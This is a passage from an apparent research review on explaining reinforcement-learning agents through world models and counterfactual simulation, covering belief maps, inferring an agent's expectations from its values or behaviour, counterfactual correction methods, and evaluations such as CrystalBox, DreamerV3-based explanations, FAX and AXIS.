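The most direct test of next-step prediction comes from Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. They trained a world model that predicts a compressed version of the next camera image for five more rounds, or epochs. During training, they measured the model's one-step error in physical terms, such as the position of an object, and how often a planner using the model reached its goal. They used three simulated environments: PushT (pushing an object on a flat surface), TwoRoom (moving through a doorway) and OGBench-Cube (handling objects in three dimensions).

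On PushT, the first epoch cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Across 15 versions of the model, from epochs 1 to 5 of three training runs, the error varied by another 15% but had almost no correlation with planning success (−0.010). This may be because success was already high and had little room to improve. To check, Cheung and He looked at starting positions that were rare in the training data, where success began at only 80%. It rose to 89% after the first epoch and was 87.5% after the fifth, although the error had kept falling.

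The other environments gave no consistent rate of exchange either:

| Environment | Change in one-step error | Change in planning success (95% interval), in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TwoRoom | −93.1% | −0.7 (−4.2 to 3.1) |
| PushT | −39.7% | 4.9 (1.1 to 8.9) |
| OGBench-Cube | −0.3% | 1.1 (−4.7 to 6.7) |

The cube result deserves little weight. The model predicted worse there than assuming everything keeps moving at the same speed, and the unmodified model's success rate ranged from 58% to 84% depending on the evaluation's random seed.

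Cheung and He list other limits. They tested one fairly small model design and one planner in simple simulated environments, with three training runs and 50 test trajectories per evaluation, which is too few to detect differences of less than about 4 to 7 percentage points. This especially weakens the evidence from the near-zero correlation, because average success on PushT changed by only about one point after the first epoch and noise could easily hide a small benefit. Including the original model changes the correlation to −0.88, but that figure depends entirely on the first epoch. They also measured error over a single step, starting from the true state each time, whereas a planner builds each prediction on the previous one. They did not establish why better prediction stopped helping, and they consider a test over full rollouts the most promising next step.

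Still, these results show that when two models both predict the next step well, a slightly lower one-step error is no reason to trust one model's contrastive claims over the other's, although this shortcut is common. A large drop in one-step error may well come with better choices, as it did in the first epoch on PushT.

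## Theory: what even an accurate simulator cannot tell

Suppose engineers build an error-free simulator, with a slip rate, physics and sensors that all match the building. It will correctly forecast what the robot does and how its trips turn out on average. But the engineers can't use it to find out what the robot had learned to expect when it chose the ramp, because that depends on the robot's training and not on the building. They also can't use it to find out whether the robot would have slipped on the ramp on a particular trip when it took the corridor, because that depends on details of the trip that nobody recorded.

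### Different futures behind the same value

Yau and colleagues base their theorem about expected futures on a small chain of states. The agent starts in state s₀ and takes two steps. Its first action leads either up to s₁ or down to s₂ and earns nothing. From s₁, going up earns 2 and going down earns 1. From s₂, going up earns 1 and going down earns 2. With γ = 1, both first actions have a Q-value of 2, since the agent can collect 2 after either one. The value of s₀ is therefore also 2, which is consistent with both "up, then up" and "down, then down".

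Yau and colleagues conclude from this one example that no method can recover the expected future from the values when policies are tied. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that one counterexample shows only that recovery sometimes fails. The proof supports only this weaker claim.

The theorem also assumes that the explainer has only the values. Someone who also has the policy and a copy of the environment can run the agent and see whether it goes up or down, which shows what the agent does but not what it learned to expect.

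When chance is involved, values can be ambiguous even without a tie between policies. Suppose a trip up the ramp can end in three ways: the robot arrives on time (10), arrives late (5) or slips (−20). A value of 8.5 fits a robot that learned to expect to slip on 5% of trips and arrive on time on the rest. It also fits a robot that learned to expect no slips but a late arrival on 30% of trips. Both robots take the ramp, for the same reward and with the same value, but the correct explanation is different for each.

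### Recording the expectation during training

Yau and colleagues' solution is to keep a second record while the agent learns. They call it a belief map, H. For each state and action, H(s, a) is a table of how often the agent expects to pass through every other state and action afterwards, with later visits discounted. Ordinary Q-learning moves the old value a small step (α) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, m:

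Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, m) − Q(s, a)]

The belief map follows the same rule, except that a visit takes the place of the reward:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, m) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. If someone multiplies every entry of H(s, a) by the reward for that entry and adds up the results, the sum is exactly Q(s, a). The proof is by induction, with R standing for the table of rewards:

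1. Before training, H and Q are both zero everywhere, so H · R = Q.
2. Suppose this holds before an update. The new H(s, a) consists of (1 − α) times the old H(s, a), plus α times 1(s, a), plus αγ times H(s′, m).
3. Multiplied by R, these parts become (1 − α)Q(s, a), αr and αγQ(s′, m). Their sum is the new Q(s, a), so the equation still holds.

The proof requires that both tables start at zero and that the reward depends only on the state and action.

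For the robot that expects some slips, the map shows 0.95 punctual arrivals, no late arrivals and 0.05 slips per trip. For the robot that expects delays, it shows 0.70 punctual arrivals, 0.30 late arrivals and no slips. Multiplying these numbers by their rewards and adding the results gives 8.5 for both, but an explainer with the maps can tell the robots apart.

The map has to be recorded during training, so it can't explain an agent that someone else has already trained. It also takes a lot of memory. One of Yau and colleagues' test environments, in which a taxi picks up a passenger, has 500 states and 6 actions, so the Q table has 3,000 entries and the full belief map has 9 million. For agents that use deep neural networks, Yau and colleagues train a second network to approximate the map. Step 1 then fails because networks start from random weights, so the guarantee is lost. They warn that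 such a map could attribute the wrong intention to an agent and lead people to make harmful corrections.

### Does the mismatch occur in practice?

Yau and colleagues compared belief maps with forward simulation in blackjack and in cartpole, where the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. In blackjack, the map revealed that the overcautious agent expected too many hands over 21.

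In cartpole, the map and the simulation disagreed even though the simulation was the agent's own training environment. Yau and colleagues think this happened because cartpole is deterministic but chaotic. The simulation always produces the same run from one exact starting point, but the agent sees the state only as one of 162 coarse bins, and small differences within a bin lead to very different runs. Its map therefore spreads over many futures, while the simulation shows only one. They did not test this explanation, but if they are right, a perfectly accurate rollout would make the agent's expectation look much more definite than it is.

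The reviewers did not think this was enough. The one who had questioned the theorem thought the problem was probably real, but wrote that the blackjack example shows only that someone can engineer such a case. The same reviewer found it unclear what the maps add to forward simulation, "a pretty easy thing to do", when there is no mismatch. The meta-reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper called the mismatch a major assumption and asked for experiments showing that it holds in the real world. Another reviewer wanted a way to check the maps, for example by building an agent whose intention is known in advance.

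These objections are fair given the evidence so far. But the ramp robot's mismatch doesn't have to be specially engineered, because it arises as soon as someone corrects the explainer's simulator without changing the robot's training.

### Recovering the agent's own model from its values

If nobody recorded a belief map, researchers can try to infer what the finished agent believes. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) introduces a method for this called P-learning. Q-learning adjusts the agent's values to fit the environment, until each value equals the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. P-learning keeps the values fixed and instead adjusts a model of the environment until the same equation holds. If the agent's values are wrong, the result is a model of a world in which they would be right, which is a reasonable definition of what the agent expects.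 The method requires the agent's values, its policy and the rewards.

How much we can infer from the values depends on whether the environment is random and on how many goals the agent has learned to pursue. In an environment with finitely many states and no randomness, Letcher and colleagues prove that one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards. The chain of Yau and colleagues is an exception because both paths yield exactly 2. If the lower path yielded 2.1, a value of 2 could only come from the upper path. The learned values would still have to be accurate, because an error of 0.05 would be enough to restore the ambiguity.

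When outcomes are random, the agent generally needs as many goals as there are states. Fewer are enough if each action has only a few possible outcomes. For an action with N known outcomes, N − 1 goals are usually enough, so the ramp, which has three outcomes, needs two. If the robot had also learned values for a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every slip, the first robot would value the ramp at 0.05 under that goal and the second at 0. Either value, together with the 8.5, would determine all three probabilities. But a robot trained for one task has no values for a second goal. Letcher and colleagues also prove that in some environments, values for a single goal are not enough even if researchers have them for every policy and every discount factor.

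The experiments needed fewer goals than the theory requires for continuous environments. For a simulated two-joint arm trained on four target positions, the learned values were inaccurate (normalised squared error of 0.57), but the extracted model was very accurate (error of 0.00012). Across networks of different sizes, agents with higher returns almost always had more accurate models (the rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98).

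In another experiment relevant to the reviewers' question, Letcher and colleagues trained two agents to drive an underpowered car up a hill, one with goals for the car's position and the other with goals for its speed. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true physics. This suggests that both agents had learned the same wrong expectation, although the error was small (0.007) and the extraction method may have caused part of it.

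Letcher and colleagues did not cover agents that see only part of the state or learn no Q-values, and they did not test very large environments, so their work leaves out many robots.

A simpler test is to change only one thing in a state and see how the agent's value estimate responds. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does this for an agent in Crafter, a survival game, and concludes that the value function forms a world model after long training. For the ramp robot, one could switch the floor from dry to wet. If the value of the ramp doesn't fall, the robot hasn't learned that wet floors matter. If it does fall, the robot may expect to slip or it may expect to be late, so the original ambiguity remains.

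### Recovering it from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* uses only the agent's choices, not its values. In the proof, the agent is given goals that it can meet in either of two ways. For example, one could have the robot bet on whether it will slip at most k times in 50 trips up the ramp, or more than k times. A competent agent picks the bet it is more likely to win, so one can estimate the slip rate by varying k and noting where the choice flips.

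The theorem limits the error of this estimate. If p is the true probability, n is the number of sub-goals that the agent can pursue in sequence, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, then the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With a slip rate of 15%, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error can be 7.6 percentage points. Bringing it below 5 points, which would be enough to show that the ramp is worse than the corridor, requires an n of about 115. For an event with a probability of 1%, the error with n = 50 can be 2.1 points, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event happens. If an agent is competent only at goals that it reaches with its very next action, we can learn nothing about the probabilities from its behaviour. The paper proves this by constructing an agent that makes the best choice whatever the probabilities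 are.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model had a low average error even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. So the method may work more widely than the proof guarantees, at least in small environments.

The theorem recovers the real environment because it assumes that the agent does well there. To recover the agent's own model, one has to assume instead that the agent acts almost as well as possible according to that model. The same procedure then returns the model, even if it is wrong. In the building where the real slip rate is 15%, the procedure would still return a rate near 5% for the robot trained in the simulator, and this is the rate needed to explain the robot's choice. But few robots can follow the wide range of goals that the procedure requires, and a robot whose planning is unreliable may not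 act consistently with what it has learned.

Researchers also need to know what the agent is trying to achieve. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that many combinations of a goal and a model fit the same behaviour, so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. For example, a robot might take the ramp because it expects few slips, even if it strongly prefers to avoid them, or because it doesn't mind slipping, even if it expects to slip often.

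### Prediction, intervention and the individual counterfactual

Knowing what the agent expected doesn't answer what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose the floor of the ramp is wet on half of all days, and that the robot slips on 25% of trips on wet days and 5% on dry days. A human operator looks at the floor each morning and sends the robot up the ramp only when it is dry. The logs don't record the state of the floor. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of question, which have different answers here:

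- Prediction: how often does the robot slip when it takes the ramp under the usual arrangements? On 5% of trips.
- Intervention: how often would it slip if someone sent it up the ramp every day? On 15% of trips.
- Individual counterfactual: the robot took the corridor on Tuesday. Would it have slipped if it had taken the ramp, with everything else as it was that day?

A world model trained on these logs learns the 5% and values the ramp at 8.5, although sending the robot up every day would be worth only 5.5. More data of the same kind won't correct this error. But if the operator's choices depend only on chance and on things the model also observes, and the logs contain enough trips up the ramp, then prediction and intervention give the same answer. An accurate simulator also gives the correct answer to the intervention question. Neither these conditions on the logs nor an accurate simulator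 is enough to answer the question about Tuesday.

*Counterfactual World Models* gives a minimal example. Let U be a hidden random number, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and let Y(a) be the outcome of action a. In one world,

Y(a) = U and Y(a′) = U

In another world,

Y(a) = U and Y(a′) = 1 − U

In both worlds, each action produces outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every trial uses only one action, no amount of data can distinguish the worlds. But suppose someone takes action a and observes 0.9. Taking a′ instead would have given 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

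A building with two ramps could have the same problem. Suppose the robot slips on 10% of trips on either ramp. If rain causes all the slips and wets both ramps, a robot that slipped on the left ramp would have slipped on the right one too. If the cause is a cleaner who mops one ramp at a time, the right ramp would have been safe. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, give a similar proof and note that the same gap applies to how often a change of action does harm. Switching from the left ramp to the right never turns a safe trip into a slip if the cause is rain, but it does so on 10% of trips if the cause is mopping. The average effect of switching is zero in both cases.

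A programmer can always get an answer about what a different action would have done by running a simulator twice with the same random numbers and changing only the action. But the answer depends on how the program turns those numbers into events. One simulator might use a random number to decide whether it rains, and another might use it to decide where the cleaner is. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that one can reassign the random numbers separately for each action without changing how often any outcome occurs. The two simulators would then pass the same tests against recorded data and still give different answers about Tuesday. To choose between them, engineers need to know the mechanism or have outcomes of both actions under the same conditions.

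### Adding the observed surprise

*Counterfactual World Models* proposes a partial repair. Start from what actually happened and add the difference that the model predicts between the two actions:

estimated outcome of a′ = observed outcome of a + predicted outcome of a′ − predicted outcome of a

Suppose a model predicts that a boat will end up 10 m north if it heads north and 10 m east if it heads east. The boat heads north and ends up 10 m north and 3 m east, so a hidden current must have pushed it 3 m east. If it had headed east instead, it would have ended up an estimated 13 m east.

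This rule is exact if the disturbance shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the action. In the example with U, the rule always gives the first world's answer, so it is wrong in the second. The rule therefore replaces missing data with an assumption that engineers can often judge from physics. If the current and the motor push the boat as separate forces, their effects add up at first. Each changes the other's effect only by moving the boat somewhere else, which takes time. For short enough steps, halving the step length cuts the remaining squared error, relative to the variance that the disturbance causes, to about a quarter. The paper also proves that no method using the same data can guarantee a faster improvement.

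The repair depends on several conditions:

- The disturbance adds its own force, as a current or a gust of wind does, and does not scale the command, as a worn motor does.
- Nothing makes or breaks contact during the step, and no motor reaches its limit.
- The step is short, and the observations show enough of the state to determine how it responds to an action.
- The model describes the outcome in suitable quantities, such as positions. The rule fails badly with raw pixels, where it leaves a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving it.
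- The logs include actions like the alternative one, and whoever chose those actions knew nothing relevant that the model can't see.

The experiments used rendered simulators in which a hidden disturbance affected every step. The researchers reran each step with the same disturbance but different actions to obtain the true counterfactuals. The results below are for four tasks: moving a robot hand, swinging a ball into a cup, reaching with an arm and carrying liquid.

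| Method | Share of variance in the true counterfactuals explained |
| --- | --- |
| World model alone | 38–46% |
| Exact simulator with the full state, but not the observed outcome | 49–51% |
| World model with the correction | 86–96% |
| World model with the correction, using outcomes shuffled between disturbances | −15% to 6% |

A negative share means the method did worse than always guessing the average. The exact simulator explained only about half the variance, and an imperfect world model that used the observed outcome did far better. The researchers set the size of the disturbances to produce the figure of one half, so it doesn't predict the share for real robots. The control with shuffled outcomes shows that the improvement came from information about the particular event.

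After a failed attempt, the correction also helped to find an action that would have reached the goal. It succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the exact simulator but did not use the outcome.

The correction failed where the theory predicted it would. When a robot pushes a block, the block's motion depends on whether the pusher touches it. Even with exact simulated averages, the correction explained between −44% and 6% of the variance in the block's velocity, while predictions that ignored the outcome explained 20–39%. The correction also did poorly when a disturbance scaled the command. If a worn motor delivers 80% of every command, a command to move 10 cm moves the robot 8 cm, which is 2 cm short. For a command of 20 cm, the correction subtracts the same 2 cm and predicts 18 cm, but the robot moves 16 cm. In the experiment with this kind of fault, the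 correction explained at most 11% of the variance, while the same model without the correction explained 41–42%.

Recorded data can reveal some of these cases in advance. If outcomes vary much more after large commands than after small ones, the disturbance probably scales the command. But the data can't prove that the correction is safe. In the example with U, the second world passes this check, but the correction fails there.

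All these results come from simulators, and the method corrects one step at a time. Explaining a whole trip would need a chain of these corrections, which the paper leaves for future work. Learning from one step helps the robot with later steps only if the disturbance persists, as it would with a miscalibrated motor but not with a single gust of wind.

Failing to handle contacts is a serious gap, because handling objects consists largely of making and breaking contact. Yang and colleagues propose inferring hidden properties such as mass and friction from what happened, then recomputing which objects would have touched if the agent had acted differently. They describe a plan for testing this but report no results.

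### Driving models that forget what happened

Developers of driving world models often describe them as able to answer counterfactual questions. Vista's developers, for example, claim it has a "counterfactual reasoning ability". Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that the usual procedure answers the intervention question instead. The model receives the video up to some moment and a new path for the car, and it generates a plausible continuation. It isn't given what was recorded after that moment. If a red car then came out of a side street, nothing in the model's input would lead it to include that car.

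To measure this, Zhang and colleagues built 186 cases in CARLA, a driving simulator. They ran each case three times: once as it "really" happened, once with the car accelerating, braking or stopping instead (the true counterfactual), and once with the same change in driving but without the event, such as the car from the side street. They then scored each generated video from 0 (like the run without the event) to 1 (like the true counterfactual). Vista and another model, DrivingWorld, had overall scores between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Their videos were usually closer to the run without the event than to the true counterfactual.

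Zhang and colleagues then gave both models the missing evidence without retraining them. Their method estimates the distance of everything in the recorded frames, redraws the scene from where the camera would have been, and lets the model fill in the parts that the recording doesn't show. The overall scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. This supports the diagnosis that the models lacked information about the episode, although some improvement was expected because the method copies the red car out of the recording.

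The score is fairly crude. When the researchers used frames from a different episode with a similar event, one version of it was 0.62–0.64, compared with 0.66–0.67 for frames from the right episode. It seems to reflect mainly whether a car appears, not whether it is the right car in the right place. A separate measure of visual difference, by contrast, more than doubled when the frames came from the wrong episode.

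Neither model had been trained on CARLA's graphics, which may have lowered their scores. The benchmark also covers only one second after the change of action, and all other road users follow a fixed script. Over a longer period, real road users would react. Zhang and colleagues note that a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down would keep walking in the redrawn video. They mention liability as a possible use for such reconstructions, but say this would require other road users to react.

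## Experiments on explanation methods, and the environment each was tested in

An error in the explainer's simulator can be found only by comparing the explanation with something other than that simulator. Most experiments on lookahead explanations do not do this. They measure whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them understand the agent, or whether it agrees with further runs in the same simulator. A method can do well on all three measures and still be wrong about the environment the agent acts in.

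### Two simulated futures side by side

To contrast two simulated futures, the 2018 method of van der Waa and colleagues needs a complete policy for the questioner's alternative. But a question like "why don't you go right until you hit a wall, and then up?" covers only a few actions, so the method fills in the rest as follows:

1. In simulation, give the agent a bonus for each action the questioner named, large enough to outweigh the agent's preference for its own action.
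2. Multiply the bonus by e^(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the current state and σ sets how far the question reaches. At a distance of σ, 37% of the bonus is left, and at 3σ almost nothing.
3. Learn the long-term value of these bonuses, Q_I, by running the transition model, and add it to the agent's own values: Q_f(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).
4. Let the agent choose its actions by Q_f. It follows the questioner's suggestion at first and gradually goes back to its own habits.
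5. Simulate both policies for the same number of steps and report the consequences that occur in only one of the runs.

An error in the transition model can affect the alternative twice, because the model shapes the alternative policy and then predicts where that policy leads.

To get a single future from a random environment, van der Waa and colleagues suggest taking the most probable transition at every step. On the ramp, the most probable outcome is a safe trip whether the slip rate is 5% or 15%, so the explanation would be identical in both cases, although the ramp is the better route only at 5%. They also mention building a Markov chain, which keeps all the outcomes with their probabilities and so would include slips at whatever rate the model uses.

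The test was a survey of 82 people about a small grid world with traps, a forest and a monster. Participants saw pairs of explanations and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. They tended to prefer explanations with plenty of information. They also tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to those of a single action, perhaps because a single action seemed too obvious in such a simple world. The survey did not test whether the predicted consequences came true. The preference for whole policies is a little awkward because errors can add up over a longer forecast.

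### Replaying recorded network conditions

CrystalBox explains controllers for video streaming and network congestion. Patel and colleagues describe the next state as depending on the current state, the action and an outside input z, such as the connection speed over the next few seconds. If z is known, a simulator can work out how long a piece of video takes to arrive and whether playback stalls. But predicting z would mean emulating the wide-area internet, which the paper calls an open research problem.

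During training, developers get around it by replaying traces. A trace is a record of the conditions on one connection over time, and the simulator simply looks up the next value at each step. This is no help once the controller is running and someone asks for an explanation, because the next value doesn't exist yet. CrystalBox therefore does all the replaying in advance:

1. Split the reward into its parts. For streaming, these are picture quality, changes in quality, and stalling.
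2. Run the finished controller in the simulator on many traces. In some runs, replace the first action with a different one, so that the data also cover alternatives.
3. For each starting state and action, add up each part of the reward over the next five steps.
4. Train a neural network to predict these sums from the state and the action.
5. When a question comes in, give the network the current state and the actions of interest, and compare the predicted parts.

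The trained network answers in less than 10 milliseconds. It has learned an average of the futures that followed similar states in the traces, so its answers are right about the live network only to the extent that the live network behaves like the traces. Its answers also omit any consequence that takes more than five steps to appear.

Patel and colleagues measure what they call fidelity. For each part c of the reward, it is the distance between the true return and the prediction:

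FD_c = ‖Q_c − Pred(Q_c)‖

The "true" return is what the controller collects when the simulator replays traces withheld from training. This tests accuracy in a simulator with new inputs, but does not measure what the controller had learned to expect.

The comparison included two simpler methods that sample a recorded trace when the question arrives, either at random or from a group of traces similar to recent conditions. CrystalBox had the lowest error for every part of the reward in both applications, for the controller's own actions and for alternatives. Patel and colleagues plot these errors but give no numbers in the text, so the result is mainly a ranking of methods, and an operator can't learn from it how far off a typical explanation is.

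The ranking matters most for rare events. The streaming traces came from a couple of months of logs on Puffer, a public live-streaming platform, and most of the connections were much faster than the highest quality requires. On such connections the right policy is to send the highest quality every time, and all three methods predicted well, but they differed more when connections were poor. When the methods were used to warn of bad outcomes from the controller's own actions, the two sampling methods missed every long stall, while CrystalBox caught most large drops with few false alarms. CrystalBox's alarms were less reliable for alternative actions, which is a weakness for contrastive claims. In streaming it caught more of the drops than the other methods but had a false-alarm rate about 5% higher, and in congestion control it raised many false alarms about lost data.

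Held-out traces are a stronger check than van der Waa and colleagues' survey, because the explainer has never seen them and the streaming ones come from real connections. They still differ from live deployment in several ways:

- The held-out streaming traces come from the same platform and the same months as the training traces. New users or new equipment would change the mix.
- The congestion-control traces are synthetic. Patel and colleagues generated them from ranges of values for throughput, latency, queue size and loss.
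- In a replay, the network doesn't react to the controller. On a live network, sending more data can slow the connection down, and no log shows how it would have reacted to an action that the controller didn't take.
- The same simulator turns the traces into stalls for both the prediction and the "true" return. If it does this wrongly, both sides are wrong in the same way and the measured error stays small.

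The streaming controller in the experiment was actually running on Puffer, so it seems feasible to compare CrystalBox's forecasts for the actions it took with what viewers then experienced. However, Patel and colleagues describe held-out traces as the best available imitation of a real-world evaluation.

Such errors could matter in practice, because Patel and colleagues also propose using the explanations to redesign the reward. In their example, an operator wonders why a controller lowers the quality in seemingly good conditions. CrystalBox compares the drop with keeping the quality steady, and the predicted stalling penalty usually accounts for the difference. The operator then cuts the weight of that penalty from 100 to 25 or 10, and the controller lowers the quality less often. If the replayed connections stall less often than the live ones, the new weight may work well in the simulator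 but give viewers more stalls.

### Pictures of the world the agent expected

Some agents have their own world model. DreamerV3, for example, learns one from experience and trains its policy on futures generated by that model. An explainer that uses the same model should be close to the agent's expectation, because the policy was trained on the model's predictions.

Wenninghoff (2024), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations*, built a prototype that shows the user the whole future an agent's world model predicts. The model predicts the next image, the policy picks an action for it, and this repeats until the model predicts that the agent has reached its goal. Wenninghoff expects the sequence to differ from the true future where chance is involved, and offers it as a view of the agent's plan and assumptions. When the agent walked in a circle in the predicted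 world, it also did not return to where it had started. In a maze, this error could make the sequence show a route that doesn't exist.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses DreamerV3 to determine what the world would have had to look like for the agent to do what the user wanted.

1. The user names the action the agent should have taken, and the world model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
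2. A reverse world model takes that state and the action and generates the state that should have come before. It is a second network, trained on the same experience with the order of time reversed.
3. The user sees the generated picture next to the real one. If the generated picture contains a stove and the real one doesn't, the missing stove is probably why the agent acted differently.

The generated picture shows a state that typically came before the desired result in training. Singh and colleagues don't report testing whether the policy chooses the desired action when given this picture, so the picture's connection to the agent's decision is indirect.

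Singh and colleagues tested the method in Crafter, a survival game to which they added a kitchen. Four agents each learned to make coffee by a made-up recipe in a fixed world of 15 by 15 squares. The researchers then changed one thing in each world. The agents had not met such changes in training, and had been deliberately overfitted so that they would fail. Seventy people watched the failures and saw four snapshots of each, and 37 of the participants also saw a generated picture with every snapshot. Participants had to name the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

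| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The two groups took about equally long, at a little over three and a half minutes per failure.

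This experiment set out to explain the mismatch between what the agent expected and its actual surroundings. The generated pictures helped because they showed the altered kitchen inaccurately and people could compare them with the snapshots. Someone who saw only a generated picture and took it for the real kitchen would have been misled. The researchers also knew what they had changed, which gave them a check independent of the world model.

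However, the test conditions were favourable. The altered kitchen was the same game with one object changed, so almost every difference between the two pictures was a clue. In a real kitchen, lighting and clutter would add many differences unrelated to the failure. Participants also knew that someone had tampered with the environment. The control group got no explanation, so it is unclear whether the reverse world model did better than a plain picture of the original kitchen would have.

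Singh and colleagues say the quality of the explanations depends on the training data. The reverse model generates states like those the agent trained on, and it may do badly when the desired situation is very different from anything the agent routinely explored. World models also tend to lose information about parts of the environment that the policy doesn't need, and questions about why the agent didn't act differently are often about those parts.

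### Whether trust follows accuracy

The people who saw generated pictures also scored higher on a survey of trust (p ≈ 0.034). This result is hard to interpret because Singh and colleagues report only an overall score, which doesn't separate trust in the agents from trust in the pictures. Every agent in the study failed at its task, so greater trust in the agents would be hard to justify. Greater trust in the pictures would make more sense, since they did help.

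More importantly, no group saw pictures from a faulty world model. It would be fairly easy to add one by deliberately damaging the model, showing its pictures to a third group, and measuring both trust and correct diagnoses. If trust rose as much as before while diagnoses got worse, people would be responding to the presence of a picture, whatever its quality. Wenninghoff raises a similar worry, that imagined futures might give people a false sense of confidence, but the project does not study it.

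*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with an agent that had learned to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms, always starting from the same room. Participants watched ten videos of the agent in training. They then saw it start in another room, from which it usually fails to reach the goal, and had to pick its real behaviour from three continuations. One wrong option showed the agent succeeding, and the other showed a different kind of failure.

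Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, but people who had watched randomly chosen training videos were right 4% of the time, and people who had watched videos of the moments when the agent was most certain about which action to take were right 15% of the time. Frost and colleagues suggest that the videos misled people, and mention that many participants seemed to assume that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

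The videos correctly showed what the agent did from its usual starting room, but the viewers applied it to another room. The engineer makes the same mistake on hearing that the ramp is worth more and taking this to be about the building.

Frost and colleagues proposed a remedy that shows the agent in less familiar situations:

1. Run the agent in its training environment and pause it at a random point.
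2. Let a separate exploration policy steer it for a fixed number of steps, to a state it rarely visits by itself.
3. Hand control back to the agent and record what it does.

People who watched these videos chose correctly 36% of the time, significantly better than the other two groups but hardly better than guessing. Each group had only ten people. On a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed from a given state, all three groups were right 63–69% of the time and did not differ significantly.

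The remedy also assumes that the environment works almost the same way after deployment, and that mainly the starting point changes. If a few spots are different, the videos can still show how the agent behaves after being thrown off course, although they can't predict what will throw it off. If the whole floor is more slippery than in the simulator, every recording is wrong, wherever it starts, and Frost and colleagues expect their method to be of little use. The exploration policy in their experiment was written by hand for this simple grid, and a more complex environment would need a learned one.

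### Testing an explanation's claims on the policy

Some of these misunderstandings are avoidable if someone tests the explanation before a person reads it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, do this for explanations written by a language model. Their method, FAX, treats a draft as a set of hypotheses about the agent:

1. A language model gathers evidence with standard explanation tools and writes a draft.
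2. It splits the draft into claims specific enough to be false, such as "the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron".
3. For each claim without solid support, it plans a test whose result the claim predicts. If the claim about iron is true, removing the iron from the game state should change the agent's action.
4. It edits the state, runs the policy on the edited state and records the chosen action, with up to three tests per claim.
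5. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out the undecided ones or marks them as uncertain.

The benchmark consists of 41 scenarios in Crafter with three policies, one that looks for diamonds, one that hoards items and one that avoids attacking monsters. To score an explanation, another copy of the language model reads it and writes five predictions, each about what the agent would do if the state were changed in a specific way. The policy then runs on each changed state, and the score is the share of predictions that match what it does.

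FAX scored 0.46 for faithfulness. The best alternative, a plain display of the tools' output with no language model, scored 0.20. A language model without tools scored 0.14 for faithfulness but 0.99 for fluency, so good writing was no sign of a correct explanation. When the language model reflected on its draft and revised it without testing its claims, it scored 0.18, so the gain came from the tests. The procedure used about 38,700 tokens per question with the tests and 14,900 without them.

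Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions failed. Some of these failures may come from the evaluator. Kim and colleagues warn that the score does not measure the share of true statements in an explanation. They did not test whether the explanations help people.

A second experiment, on three well-known datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, shows that an explanation can easily score well on faithfulness to a classifier when it is only accurate about the world. A language model that never queried the classifier scored 0.74, slightly above FAX's 0.70, probably because it could guess from general knowledge which factors matter. When Kim and colleagues removed the most important factor from each classifier's data and retrained the classifier, FAX scored higher than the language model.

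FAX has the opposite limitation with forecasts. Its tests show which action the policy chooses in an edited state, but not what happens next. Suppose the explanation is that the ramp robot takes the ramp because the floor is dry. If changing the floor to wet in the robot's input makes it switch to the corridor, the claim passes. But if the explanation is that the robot takes the ramp because it will arrive safely, no edit to its input can show whether it will, because that depends on the building. Even the benchmark's questions about an agent's future plans test only single actions in edited states.

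FAX's tests need no model of what follows an action, so a wrong slip rate in the simulator can't distort them. They are therefore a useful check on fidelity, as long as the edited states resemble those the policy would meet in practice. Kim and colleagues caution against reading "verified" as a guarantee and worry that people may relax their oversight when they see the word.

### Questioning a traffic simulator

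Driving puts more weight on the simulator, because the consequences of an action depend on how other drivers respond. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model run its own experiments in a simulator. Their method is called AXIS:

1. The language model receives the positions and movements of the visible vehicles and a question, such as why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane.
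2. It chooses a query. It can remove a vehicle, add one, make one carry out a different manoeuvre at a certain time, or look up what one was doing.
3. The simulator goes back to the relevant moment, applies the change and runs forward to the end.
4. The language model reads the result as text, drafts an explanation and chooses the next query. It can stop whenever it has enough information.
5. After at most a fixed number of rounds, it writes a final explanation from everything it has found.

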